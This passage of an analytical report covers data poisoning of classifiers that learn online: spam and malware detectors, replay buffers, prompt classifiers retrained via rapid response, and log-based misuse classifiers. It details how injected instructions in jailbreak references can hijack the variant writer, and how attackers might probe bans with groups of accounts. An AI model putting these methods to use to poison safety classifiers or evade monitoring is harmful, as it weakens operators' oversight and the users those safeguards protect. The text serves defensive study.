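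They also distinguished two goals for the attacker. In the semi-online setting, the attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, as when an operator trains a classifier on a stream and then releases it. In the fully-online setting, the attacker tries to maximize the sum of the errors made by every version of the classifier. An example is an attack on a spam filter that sorts mail while it learns.

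Their attacker knew in advance every example in the stream and the order in which they would arrive, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings. The attacker could replace up to K examples with any others in a permitted range. No outsider knows this much about future mail, so the experiments overstate what a spammer could achieve, but they do show where a well-informed attacker would concentrate the poison.

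| Learning rate | Attacker targets the final classifier | Attacker targets all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Falls with 1/√t | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
| Falls with 1/t | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

These positions come from two attacks. One repeatedly changed whichever example had the most influence, and the other searched for the best run of K consecutive examples to change. A third attack generally did more damage to the fully-online classifiers. It altered a block of examples at the beginning to teach the classifier a false rule, then altered others at regular intervals to maintain it.

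Wang and Chaudhuri ran the attacks on a public spam collection, two sets of images and artificial data. The attacks reduced accuracy substantially on everything except the artificial data. They did more damage than either an older method that ignored the order of the stream or reversing the labels of K examples. The attacker kept the original labels and altered the features. The altered features no longer had to match the label, so this isn't correct-label poisoning in the usual sense.

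The classifier whose learning rate fell fastest was the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that it depended too heavily on a few early examples. This limits the result for the centroid detector, where a long memory protected the operator because the starting data were clean. A long memory also preserves any poison that an attacker adds at the start.

### Many quiet updates and one harmful one

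*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy roughly stable for many updates and then makes it collapse in one. An operator who watches accuracy after each update might therefore not notice the poisoning before it does much harm.

The attack exploits the way a neural network learns from a batch of examples. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new batch and g_test the gradient on a separate set of test examples. After one update with learning rate β, the error on the test examples changes by approximately

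−β × (g_test · g_new).

Normally the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the product in brackets is positive and the error falls. During the quiet phase, the attacker alters each batch to keep accuracy up and to move the network towards a state where this product is negative for one particular later batch, the trigger. When the trigger arrives, learning from it makes the network worse at everything else. The trigger can be an ordinary, unaltered batch.

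Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained it on clean data for 20,000 updates of 100 images each, then ran the quiet phase for another 1,000 updates. In the paper's most striking result, accuracy was 82.09% after the quiet phase and fell to 27.66% after a single update on a clean trigger batch. Without a quiet phase, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

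That result appears to come from the simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send their proposed changes to its weights. A malicious device can send almost any numbers. Someone who submits emails, files or prompts doesn't have that access, so the online-learning simulation is more relevant to them. In that simulation, the attacker could alter only the images, and only by small amounts.

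| Online simulation | Before trigger | After trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trigger, no quiet phase | 83.38% | 84.07% |
| Clean trigger after the basic quiet phase | 80.90% | 76.94% |
| Poisoned trigger, no quiet phase | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Poisoned trigger after the strongest quiet phase | 81.34% | 69.35% |

In the two rows with a poisoned trigger, the attacker could make the largest image changes that the researchers tried. A fall of 12 percentage points in one update is serious, but much smaller than the collapse in the other simulation. In these four tests, the attacker altered every image in every batch of the quiet phase and could read the network's weights at each step. When the attacker altered only 10% of each batch, the largest fall was about 6 points.

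A poisoning rate averaged over all updates can be misleading. Pang and colleagues calculate that 1,000 fully poisoned updates after 20,000 clean ones make up only 4.76% of the data the network has seen, but the attacker supplies all of the new data during those 1,000 updates. An operator whose attackers send 5% of each week's inputs faces a much weaker attack, even though the overall rate is about the same.

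In the simulation with the large collapse, a very tight limit on how much any single batch could change the network kept accuracy at 80.98% after the trigger. Such a limit also slows ordinary learning, so the classifier adapts less well to drift. If the operator updates the classifier offline, testing each new version before release would also catch a collapse as sudden and large as this one. The attack is more dangerous when the model keeps serving users while it learns.

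### When the classifier labels its own training data

The attacks above work only if the attacker's inputs get past a detector or into a training stream. When the classifier also supplies the labels, as with pseudo-labels, each success can make the next one easier, because each version of the classifier labels the training data for the next.

*ADAPT* describes the usual safeguard, a confidence threshold τ. The classifier estimates the probability of each label, and the operator keeps an input for training only if the higher probability is at least τ. This removes doubtful labels but keeps the classifier's confident mistakes.

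An invented example shows how an attacker could work around the threshold. A classifier gives each input a score from 0 to 10. It was trained on 100 benign inputs with an average score of 2 and 100 malicious inputs with an average of 8, and it puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 5. The operator trains only on new inputs that score at least 1 point away from the boundary. In each round, the attacker sends 100 inputs that score exactly 1 point below the current boundary, and the classifier labels them all benign.

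| Round | Score of the attacker's inputs | New benign average | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 5.91 |

A malicious file that scores 5.6 fails at the start but passes after the second round. The second round's inputs would not have worked at the start, because their score of 4.5 was then too close to the boundary for the operator to train on them. The boundary moves less each round because the operator keeps all the old data, and it would approach 7 if the attack continued forever.

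A stricter threshold would slow the attack. If the operator required a distance of 3 points, the attacker's inputs could score no higher than 2 and the boundary would not move towards the malware. But the operator would also discard every genuine benign input that scores above 2, and the classifier would learn little about how benign inputs are changing.

The loop can fail even when nobody attacks it. *ADAPT* describes this happening to DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector designed to run without new human labels after its initial training. DroidEvolver updated a group of simple classifiers using their own verdicts as labels, known as pseudo-labels. A later study tested it with a realistic proportion of malware and found that its performance dropped suddenly and severely as it reinforced its own errors, which researchers call self-poisoning. An improved version still deteriorated rapidly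 after a short time if it relied on pseudo-labels alone.

*ADAPT* tries to prevent this in several ways. It reports that drift reduces the classifier's confidence more for malware than for benign files, so a single threshold would tend to leave new malware out of the training set. It therefore uses a separate, adjustable threshold for each class. It also trains on blends of pairs of examples, a technique called mixup, which tends to make the classifier's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. Every monthly update includes the original, properly labelled data as well as the new pseudo-labels.

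*ADAPT* reports better results than competing methods on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files, but the drift in those collections is natural. Confidence is a poor defence against an attacker who can build inputs that the classifier labels confidently. Retaining the original data slows the attacker down, as in the example above. The operator can further weaken the feedback loop by taking labels from something other than the learned part of the classifier, as SpamAssassin's auto-learning does.

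### Replay buffers

A neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned from older data. Operators can counter this with a replay buffer, a store of old examples that they mix into each update. A buffer of clean examples makes the network harder to poison. But if an attacker gets a mislabeled example into the buffer, the operator may train on it many times.

Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 examples, and each update trains on a random 1,000 of them and then replaces a random 200 with new ones. An example stays in the buffer for 50 updates on average, and about five of those updates train on it. With weekly updates, a single wrong label can influence training for about a year. To remove it sooner, the operator has to find it, which is hard if they record only the current buffer and not where each example came from.

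The attacker still has to get the example into the buffer. If the operator fills the buffer by sampling randomly from all traffic, the attacker's share of the buffer will roughly match their share of the traffic. If the operator prefers unusual or difficult examples, an attacker who knows the rule may be able to get a larger share, as with the rules for choosing which inputs analysts review.

### How much an operator should remember

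A detector that forgets older data is easier to poison, but it also recovers faster. In the table, an attacker moves the centroid detector's centre by 0.18 radii and stops. The detector then receives only genuine inputs and accepts them all.

| | Window of 1,000 inputs | All data kept, 100,000 clean inputs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attack inputs needed | 180 | about 19,700 |
| Genuine inputs needed to halve the shift | about 690 | about 120,000 |

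The detector with the longer memory takes over 100 times as much effort to poison and over 100 times as long to recover. It follows genuine drift just as slowly, and following drift was the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise.

If the attacker supplies a steady share of the traffic, a longer memory only delays the attack. The balance between attack inputs and genuine inputs is the same whether the detector discards old inputs or keeps them, so the centre approaches the same limit, ν/(1 − ν). At a share of 16%, by this calculation, the furthest of the 20 exploits gets through after about 3,300 requests in total if the detector uses a window of 1,000, and after about 27,000 if it starts with 1,000 clean requests and keeps everything.

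Forgetting old inputs can't repair every shift. After a large enough attack, the detector starts to reject genuine traffic, so that traffic no longer enters the average. The detector then can't recover unless the operator restores a saved version.

Some samples are also worth keeping permanently. In the red-herring attack on Polygraph, a single copy of the worm without token X was enough to remove X from the signature. If the operator later discards that copy and keeps only recent ones, the worm's author can bring X back, wait for the signature to require it, and then drop X again.

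Wang and Chaudhuri recommend averaging so that no version depends heavily on a few inputs. Their example averages all versions from the second half of the run so far. This smooths out a short burst of poison, but they did not test it against an attack designed to defeat it.

An operator can also choose which data to keep by how trustworthy it is instead of by its age. Suppose the centroid detector always gives weight w to a set of verified clean inputs and 1 − w to recent traffic. Even an attacker who supplies all the recent traffic can then move the centre by at most (1 − w)/w radii, or one radius if the weights are equal. To keep out all 20 exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured, w would have to be about 95%. The detector would then follow only about 5% of any genuine change in traffic until someone verified new data.

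## Prompt classifiers retrained on caught jailbreaks

A detector that averages thousands of inputs changes only slightly with each input an attacker plants. But a classifier that screens prompts for an AI model may have just one or two examples of a new attack to learn from. Rapid response has a language model write more examples to make up for the shortage. An attacker who can influence what that model writes may need very few inputs to change the next version of the classifier.

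Some jailbreaks get a model past its safety training by hiding a forbidden request in a story or a cipher, and others by leading up to it gradually over a long conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work for the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need reliable answers to many such questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

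A prompt classifier is often a language model that the operator has fine-tuned (trained further) on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Some operators also screen the protected model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past two classifiers when one read the prompt and the other read the answer, because an answer in coded language can look harmless without the prompt. When a single classifier read both together, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

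### From one caught jailbreak to a thousand

People had broken even the best published defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked in *Rapid Response* how quickly an operator could repair a classifier after someone had fooled it. Their method has five steps.

1. A jailbreak gets past the classifier, and the AI model answers it.
2. The operator finds out afterwards, for example because a person or a slower program reviews the answer. The caught jailbreak becomes a reference.
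3. A second language model, the variant writer, summarises the reference's strategy and writes jailbreaks in the same style for other forbidden requests.
4. The operator labels all the variants malicious and mixes them with benign prompts.
5. The operator fine-tunes the classifier on the mixture and resets its threshold so that it refuses benign prompts about as often as before.

Nobody has to label the variants one by one. They count as malicious because the reference was malicious.

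Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three AI models, each behind the Llama Guard 2 classifier. The variant writer produced 1,000 variants per strategy. After the operator caught a single example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%. The success rate fell by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a cipher that the classifier had not trained on. Text-pattern filters also worked well against familiar attacks but were much less effective against the altered ones.

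Much of this improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the caught jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The training set was the same size in both cases, so the difference came from the variety of the examples, not their number.

Rapid response can't start until at least one attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues considered it better suited to harms that require long use of a jailbroken model than to harms that a single answer could cause. None of their simulated attackers tried to influence the retraining. The researchers warned that adversaries who knew the method might design attacks to exploit it, and called for research on such attacks.

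### What Anthropic discloses about its training data

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several accounts of its prompt classifiers. In one, Sharma and colleagues describe classifiers trained on synthetic data. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model write matching prompts and answers. They bought additional benign examples from outside contractors and used no production data for that pool. They did use live traffic to measure the refusal rate, which rose by 0.38 percentage points.

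An outsider had little influence on such a training set. One possible route was the descriptions of known jailbreak techniques that the researchers gave a language model when asking it to invent new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their 2026 classifiers on synthetic data, and used live traffic to measure how often the finished system flagged a conversation.

Rapid response gives outsiders a more direct route. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists three ways the company learns of new jailbreaks. Offline monitors search past conversations for harmful ones, within limits set by privacy and data retention. A bug bounty programme pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifier within days to weeks of learning of a jailbreak, for example by training it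 on machine-written variants.

Submitting poison through the bug bounty would take a lot of work. Researchers have to apply for an invitation, and finding a universal jailbreak is hard. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people in an earlier public challenge got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anyone can send jailbreaks to the service or post them on a forum, but they can only poison the classifier if Anthropic notices them and uses them for training.

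Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while trying to break its classifiers. It trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and the success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but releasing it could take days.

The new classifier also had a higher false positive rate on a set of graduate-level questions, up from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the increase to broader blocking of biology content and thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably help. Nobody caused the increase deliberately, so an operator who saw a similar one after an attack might well attribute it to ordinary retraining.

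Neither 2025 report gives the number of jailbreaks Anthropic catches in live traffic or the share of the training set that comes from them. Neither describes any check for poison in the references or the variants. This is weak evidence that no such checks exist, because the safeguards report is redacted and Sharma and colleagues also withheld details for security. The reports present rapid response as something Anthropic has tested and intends to use, but they give no example of a released classifier that Anthropic had already retrained on a user's jailbreak.

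### Planting text through the variant writer

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* how an attacker could exploit the variant writer. (The Huang and colleagues who wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2011 are a different team.) *Rapid Poison* describes rapid response as deployed in Anthropic's safeguards, which goes further than the 2025 reports. The first author lists Anthropic as an affiliation, so the team may have known more than the company had published.

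Their attacker can submit only jailbreaks, and cannot set labels or change the benign prompts in the training set. But the variant writer has to read the references, and language models sometimes follow instructions planted in text they are given to process (prompt injection). If the injection succeeds, the variant writer produces harmless text of the attacker's choice instead of new jailbreaks, and the operator trains the classifier on that text labeled as malicious.

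The operator might check that each reference is a real jailbreak before passing it on. Huang and colleagues simulated this check with a language model, which couldn't distinguish the poisoned references from the ordinary ones. It classified 97% of the poisoned references and 90% of the ordinary ones as harmful, and 88% and 89%, respectively, as pursuing their intended forbidden request.

The references were correctly labelled, like the worms to which Newsome and colleagues added red herrings. But the training examples are harmless prompts labelled as malicious, as in the label spoofing attack on Android malware detectors. The operator checks the label on a reference, then copies it to training examples that nobody has checked.

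Huang and colleagues also tried poisoning without prompt injection, for instance by adding a product's name to real jailbreaks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the classifier blocked between 6% and 9.5% of harmless prompts that mentioned the name, compared with about 95% or more with prompt injection. Poisoning with only correctly labeled examples therefore worked against this classifier, but much less well than the attacks that hijacked the variant writer.

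### How far each reference goes

The simulated operator had 300 references for each of three jailbreak strategies, or 900 in total. The variant writer produced 1,000 variants per strategy, and the operator added 3,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Three steps determine the attacker's share of these 6,000 training examples.

1. The 300 references for one strategy share 1,000 variants, so each produces 3.33 on average.
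2. An attacker who controls 18 references therefore controls about 60 variants.
3. These make up 60/6,000, or 1%, of the training set.

This is the poisoning rate if every injection works. Some failed, so the real rate was lower.

The 18 poisoned references were 2% of all references, and their 60 variants were 2% of all variants. The variant writer multiplied everyone's references by the same factor, so the attacker's share of the malicious examples stayed at 2%. The attacker's share of the whole training set rose because the number of benign prompts stayed fixed. Without variants, that share would have been about 0.5%, or 18 of 3,900 examples (900 references and 3,000 benign prompts).

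Huang and colleagues write in their closing impact statement that a single crafted input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their experiments it expanded into three or four. The larger figure would be realistic for an operator who has caught only a few examples of a strategy. The table keeps the training set at 6,000 and assumes that the strategy has 1,000 variants and that every injection works.

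| References caught for the strategy | Variants per reference | Share of training set from one poisoned reference | Poisoned references needed for about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.7% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.17% | 6 |
| 300 | 3.3 | 0.06% | 18 |

Peng and colleagues' best-known results belong in the first row because the operator had one example of each strategy. An attacker has the most influence when the operator has hardly seen a strategy before, which is also when rapid response is most useful. The operator could reduce this influence by limiting the number of variants per reference, but the classifier would then learn less from a genuine new attack.

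### False positives on chosen topics

The classifier in these experiments was Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta. Huang and colleagues tried to make it block harmless prompts that shared a particular format, subject or name. The table gives results with 1% of the training set poisoned.

| What the attacker targeted | Harmless target prompts blocked | Other harmless prompts blocked |
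|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | at most 8% in any other format |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | at most 2% in any other format |
| One of five academic subjects | 77.8% on average | 4.7% on average |
| Prompts that mention ChatGPT | 95% | under 12% of those that mention Claude or Gemini |

The format tests used exam questions from the MMLU collection, rewritten in different formats. Classifiers trained without poison blocked almost none of them. The poisoned classifiers also blocked between 85% and 100% of questions from a separate collection when those questions were in the targeted format, so they had learned to react to the format and not just to the planted questions.

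The results for individual subjects varied much more. The classifier blocked 98% of questions on professional law and 96% on econometrics, but only 47% on high school biology. Poisoning aimed at econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning. To stay unnoticed, an attacker would have to choose a subject that shares little vocabulary with others.

It was also hard to target one name without affecting the others. In one set of runs, the researchers trained the classifier on smaller batches, so it learned from fewer examples at each step. Poisoning aimed at Gemini blocked 98% of prompts that mentioned Gemini, but also 47% of those that mentioned Claude and 56% of those that mentioned ChatGPT. The operator chooses the batch size, so the attacker can't be sure how precise the attack will be.

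Fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations without these names were blocked. An operator who measured only the overall refusal rate might therefore miss the attack. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of harmless prompts, the rate that Anthropic reports for a month of traffic through its 2026 system. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the attacker's topic and the poisoned classifier blocks all of these, the overall rate rises to 0.06%. If one prompt in 100 does, the rate rises to about 1%, which the operator would surely notice.

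Huang and colleagues also tried to make the classifier block harmless prompts in general. In their introduction, they claim a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the training data poisoned. In their results section, they report 39% to 50% on four collections of prompts with 5% poisoned, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poison. They do not reconcile the 88% figure with the 39% to 50% range, but the range is safer to rely on because it is tied to particular test collections.

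A poisoning rate of 5% would require 90 poisoned references, or one in ten of the operator's references. Any test on ordinary prompts would also reveal the attack. The operator could then refuse to release the classifier, or could raise its threshold, which would let more attacks through, as with a poisoned spam filter.

Poisoning could also make the classifier miss malicious prompts, with false negative rates of up to 96% on one set of harmful requests.

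### Two defences against poisoned references

Huang and colleagues first tested a filter, a language model that checked each reference for injected instructions before the variant writer read it. The filter missed 10.3% of the poisoned references and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Its miss rate depended on what the attacker was trying to block, and reached 24.1% for references aimed at blocking programming tasks.

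With 18 poisoned references among 900, a filter with these average error rates would flag about 16 poisoned and 34 clean ones. Someone could read all 50 before the next update. The filter would miss about two poisoned references, which would supply about six training examples, or 0.1% of the training set. Huang and colleagues did not report how a classifier would behave after training on so few poisoned examples.

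An attacker could try to make up for the losses by submitting more references. To get 18 past the filter, the attacker would need to submit about 175 at the average miss rate or 75 at the highest. Most of the 175 would set off the filter, so the operator would probably notice the attack.

Removing injected text from a reference is harder than detecting it. When the filter tried, it deleted the whole reference in 35% of the correctly flagged cases and left traces of the injection in another 56%. An operator who discards flagged references avoids this problem but also loses the jailbreaks they contain. If a flagged reference is the only example of a new strategy, the classifier won't learn to block that strategy, which may suit the attacker just as well. A person could write a clean version by hand, but that would lose some of the speed that makes rapid response attractive.

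The other defence was to replace the variant writer with Meta SecAlign, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained to resist prompt injection. It did not follow the injected instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law, the only target in this test, fell from 98% to 0%.

A variant writer that resists injection might write worse variants, as Huang and colleagues expected of models built only for paraphrasing. The loss may be small for SecAlign, a modified version of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, since Peng and colleagues got their main results with an ordinary Llama model of that size. They also found that replacing the weakest variant writer with the strongest lowered the success rate of attacks by about 40%, much less than adding variants did in the first place. Nobody has published a direct comparison of SecAlign's variants with those of a stronger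 model that is less resistant to injection.

An operator could also inspect the variants after the model has written them. The false-positive attacks fill the training set with exam questions and everyday requests, which look nothing like jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues mention such a check but did not test it. They worried that a strict definition of a valid variant would exclude some of the variety the classifier needs. Their own check on references gives some idea of how much might be excluded, since it failed to recognise 10% of the ordinary jailbreaks as harmful.

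### What one simulated update leaves open

The attacks used fixed, handwritten instructions, whereas a determined attacker would revise them after each failure. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past several detectors and SecAlign itself. The defences are therefore probably weaker than the paper's results suggest, and the attacks may be more effective than reported, at least against an operator who uses no defence.

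Other parts of the simulation made the attacker's job easier. The researchers placed the poisoned references directly among the operator's references. In a deployed system, each one would first have to get past the existing classifier, produce a harmful answer and be noticed by the operator. The simulated check judged only whether the text looked harmful, not whether it made a protected model misbehave. A person who read the reference might also notice the extra instructions, since a fairly cheap language model found them nine times out of ten.

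Google's Gemini models wrote the variants because GPT and Claude models refused to write jailbreaks. A developer can use an internal model without such restrictions, as Sharma and colleagues did for their synthetic data, but no published test shows how readily such a model would follow injected instructions. The choice of classifier also matters. Llama Guard 4 received only the prompt, while Cunningham and colleagues' system also reads the answer and uses signals from inside the AI model, either of which might help it recognise that an exam question is harmless.

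The size of the training set could matter even more. Suppose an operator trains on 600,000 examples instead of 6,000, in the same proportions. If the attacker needs to poison a fixed share, a 1% poisoning rate would require 1,800 poisoned references instead of 18. But Huang and colleagues cite research by Souly and others that found that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. If the same holds for prompt classifiers, a larger training set would offer little protection. Huang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in their experiments, but not the size of the training set.

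They also covered only one round of retraining. An operator who keeps every reference and writes new variants for each update would give a poisoned reference another chance to do harm each time. An operator who fine-tunes the latest classifier on new references alone might gradually remove the poison's effect. Complaints from users could speed up recovery, and Anthropic says it collects feedback on false positives. But an attacker could submit fresh poison before every update and use the released classifier to see which attempts worked. It is unclear whether the poison would build up as Kloft and Laskov calculated for a simple traffic detector, because a fine-tuned language model has no single centre that moves by a predictable amount.

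The effort needed to attack a working service also depends on how many jailbreaks the operator catches, a number Anthropic does not publish. If a provider trains on 50 references between updates, one poisoned reference makes up 2%, the same share as in the experiments. If it trains on 50,000, the attacker would have to get 1,000 poisoned references caught to reach that share.

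## Classifiers that screen usage logs

Rapid response begins when an operator discovers that a jailbreak has worked. One way to discover this is to search usage logs, the records of past conversations. The programs that search them are also misuse classifiers. A log classifier runs after the user gets an answer, while a prompt classifier must run before, so a log classifier can use an account's whole history or compare thousands of accounts. It runs too late to block the answer, but the operator can ban the user based on its output.

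### From a conversation to a ban

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company screens their use in four steps.

1. Classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful content and rate its severity.
2. Another program looks for patterns in each customer's use. A customer's score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts.
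3. A language model may review a sample of the flagged material. If its confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may decide instead.
4. Once the review has confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. If the abuse is severe or continues, Microsoft may suspend the customer's access or end it.

Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that has a language model summarise conversations and then groups similar ones into clusters. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

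These accounts were all part of a forbidden operation, but each request was harmless. If an operator gave each conversation its account's label, a classifier that reads one conversation at a time might learn to flag ordinary keyword requests. In the allergy attack, Autograph similarly generated rules against harmless packets because a hostile machine had sent them.

Investigators can also use evidence from outside the logs. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known hacking groups. Someone had reportedly used the email address behind at least one account to send phishing messages. For OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators compared the tactics one user described with activity they could find online.

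Most verdicts probably get much less work than this. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million accounts banned for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, and the July edition (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

Appeals correct some of the mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans, and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with 4% in the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because few banned users appeal. Someone who can easily open another account may not bother, whether or not the ban was fair.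 Appeals also reveal only false positives, because users whose misuse went unnoticed have no ban to appeal.

Even a justified ban can be a poor training label. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, and such an account may contain only ordinary conversations.

### When a language model gives the first verdict

Operators with millions of accounts to judge need an automated source of labels. *Clio* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The model read a random sample of conversations and rated how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5. *Clio* reported that this method was highly reliable and treated the ratings as ground truth.

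They then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures mostly agreed, but with many exceptions. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for résumé help, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of role-play with "sensitive themes", they flagged only 31% of conversations.

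This comparison can't reveal errors that the labelling model and the classifiers share. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as "prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models". A Claude model that labels data for another Claude model may make some of the same errors, as antivirus engines can repeat each other's mistakes.

The labelling model also reads text written by the person it is judging. That person could plant instructions in a conversation, just as Huang and colleagues hijacked the variant writer with instructions planted in jailbreaks. The *Clio* paper acknowledges that adversaries might be able to hide harmful behaviour from the tool. Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster alone, and a small group of authorised staff reviewed suspicious clusters.

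### Which verdicts return to training

Developers disclose little about how they reuse these verdicts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists improvements to its classifiers among the steps that follow an investigation. In one case, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts behind a cybercrime operation and then built a classifier for that kind of activity. It didn't say whether it trained the classifier on the banned users' conversations.

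An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use conversations flagged for review to train models for its trust and safety team. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes another version under which Anthropic could use flagged conversations to improve detection even if the user had opted out of training. These clauses don't show how often Anthropic uses flagged conversations in these ways.

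Microsoft says it does not use prompts and answers from its automated review to train the AI model or other systems. An attacker who triggered that review would therefore have no direct influence on later training, though Microsoft could still learn from the case in other ways, such as by changing a rule.

### What an outsider would have to do

To poison a log classifier, an attacker first needs conversations in the logs, and these are easy to produce. The 11.4 million bans suggest that accounts are also easy to get, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people ran the banned accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. Similar code could presumably run accounts on an AI service.

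But a tool like Clio looks for large numbers of similar conversations. It found one group of accounts because they all used the same complex prompt structure. The attacker's influence also depends on whether the operator counts conversations, accounts or operations. Suppose an attacker runs 500 accounts with 20 flagged conversations each, and the operator flags a million conversations from 200,000 accounts in total. The attacker supplies 1% of the training set if the operator uses every flagged conversation, but 0.25% if the operator uses one per account. If investigators recognise the accounts as a single operation and keep one example of it, the attacker's share is close to zero.

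The attacker then has to predict what the system will flag. Getting flagged on purpose is probably easy, since Microsoft tells customers that repeated jailbreak attempts raise their score. *Clio* also lists harmless text that set off Anthropic's classifiers in 2024, such as résumés, which an attacker could have used to put harmless text in the suspicious pool. Verdicts on groups of accounts are harder to predict because they depend partly on what other users do. The only evidence for this is the developers' descriptions of their systems.

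Influencing the verdict is harder when people investigate and use outside evidence, such as who registered the account, because instructions planted in a conversation can't change that evidence. A verdict is more vulnerable when a language model gives it alone or when it rests on the assumption that an account's owner is its user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets a program use an AI model on the company's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The conversations were malicious, but a classifier that judged the account by its logs would have blamed the company. That mistake would have had the same effect as label spoofing, although the criminals wanted access to the model and were not trying to poison anything.

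Anthropic's European report describes user reports as a second source of cases alongside automated detection, so false reports are another way to influence verdicts, as they were for spammers on Gmail. An attacker could also appeal a ban with a plausible excuse. The figures on overturned bans don't show how often people succeed by lying.

An attacker who wants to refine the poison also has to learn how the classifier judged each test conversation. A ban provides some information, but it arrives later than a refusal and may not reveal which conversation caused it. The attacker could partly overcome this by using several accounts. Ten accounts can form 1,023 different groups of one or more, so the attacker could assign each of 1,000 test conversations to a different group and run it on every account in that group. If exactly one conversation causes bans, the attacker can identify it from which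 accounts were banned. This fails if a ban requires repeated abuse, or if the operator links the ten accounts and bans them all.

Some attackers already automate a similar kind of testing. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild any detected malware until it was no longer caught. The group was evading other companies' detectors, which give much faster and clearer feedback than a ban does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a likely Russian influence operation returned after earlier enforcement, so a ban doesn't always stop an attacker from trying again.

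An attacker may also find it easier to switch to another developer's model than to poison the classifier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models for different parts of their work. If one developer keeps banning an attacker, the attacker can move that part of the work elsewhere, and the first developer's investigators then see even less of the operation.

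Finally, the poisoned conversations have to reach the next training set. This is the least certain step, because developers don't publish how many flagged conversations they train on or how they choose them. Any that do reach it might stay for a long time. According to an older Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, the company could keep flagged prompts for up to two years. If an operator kept data that long and retrained monthly on all of it, one poisoned conversation could influence 24 updates.

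### An experiment with security alerts

Three recent experiments tested systems similar to log classifiers, but none retrained a log classifier on its own verdicts. Applying their results to log classifiers is therefore an inference, as it is for the results on worms, spam and malware.

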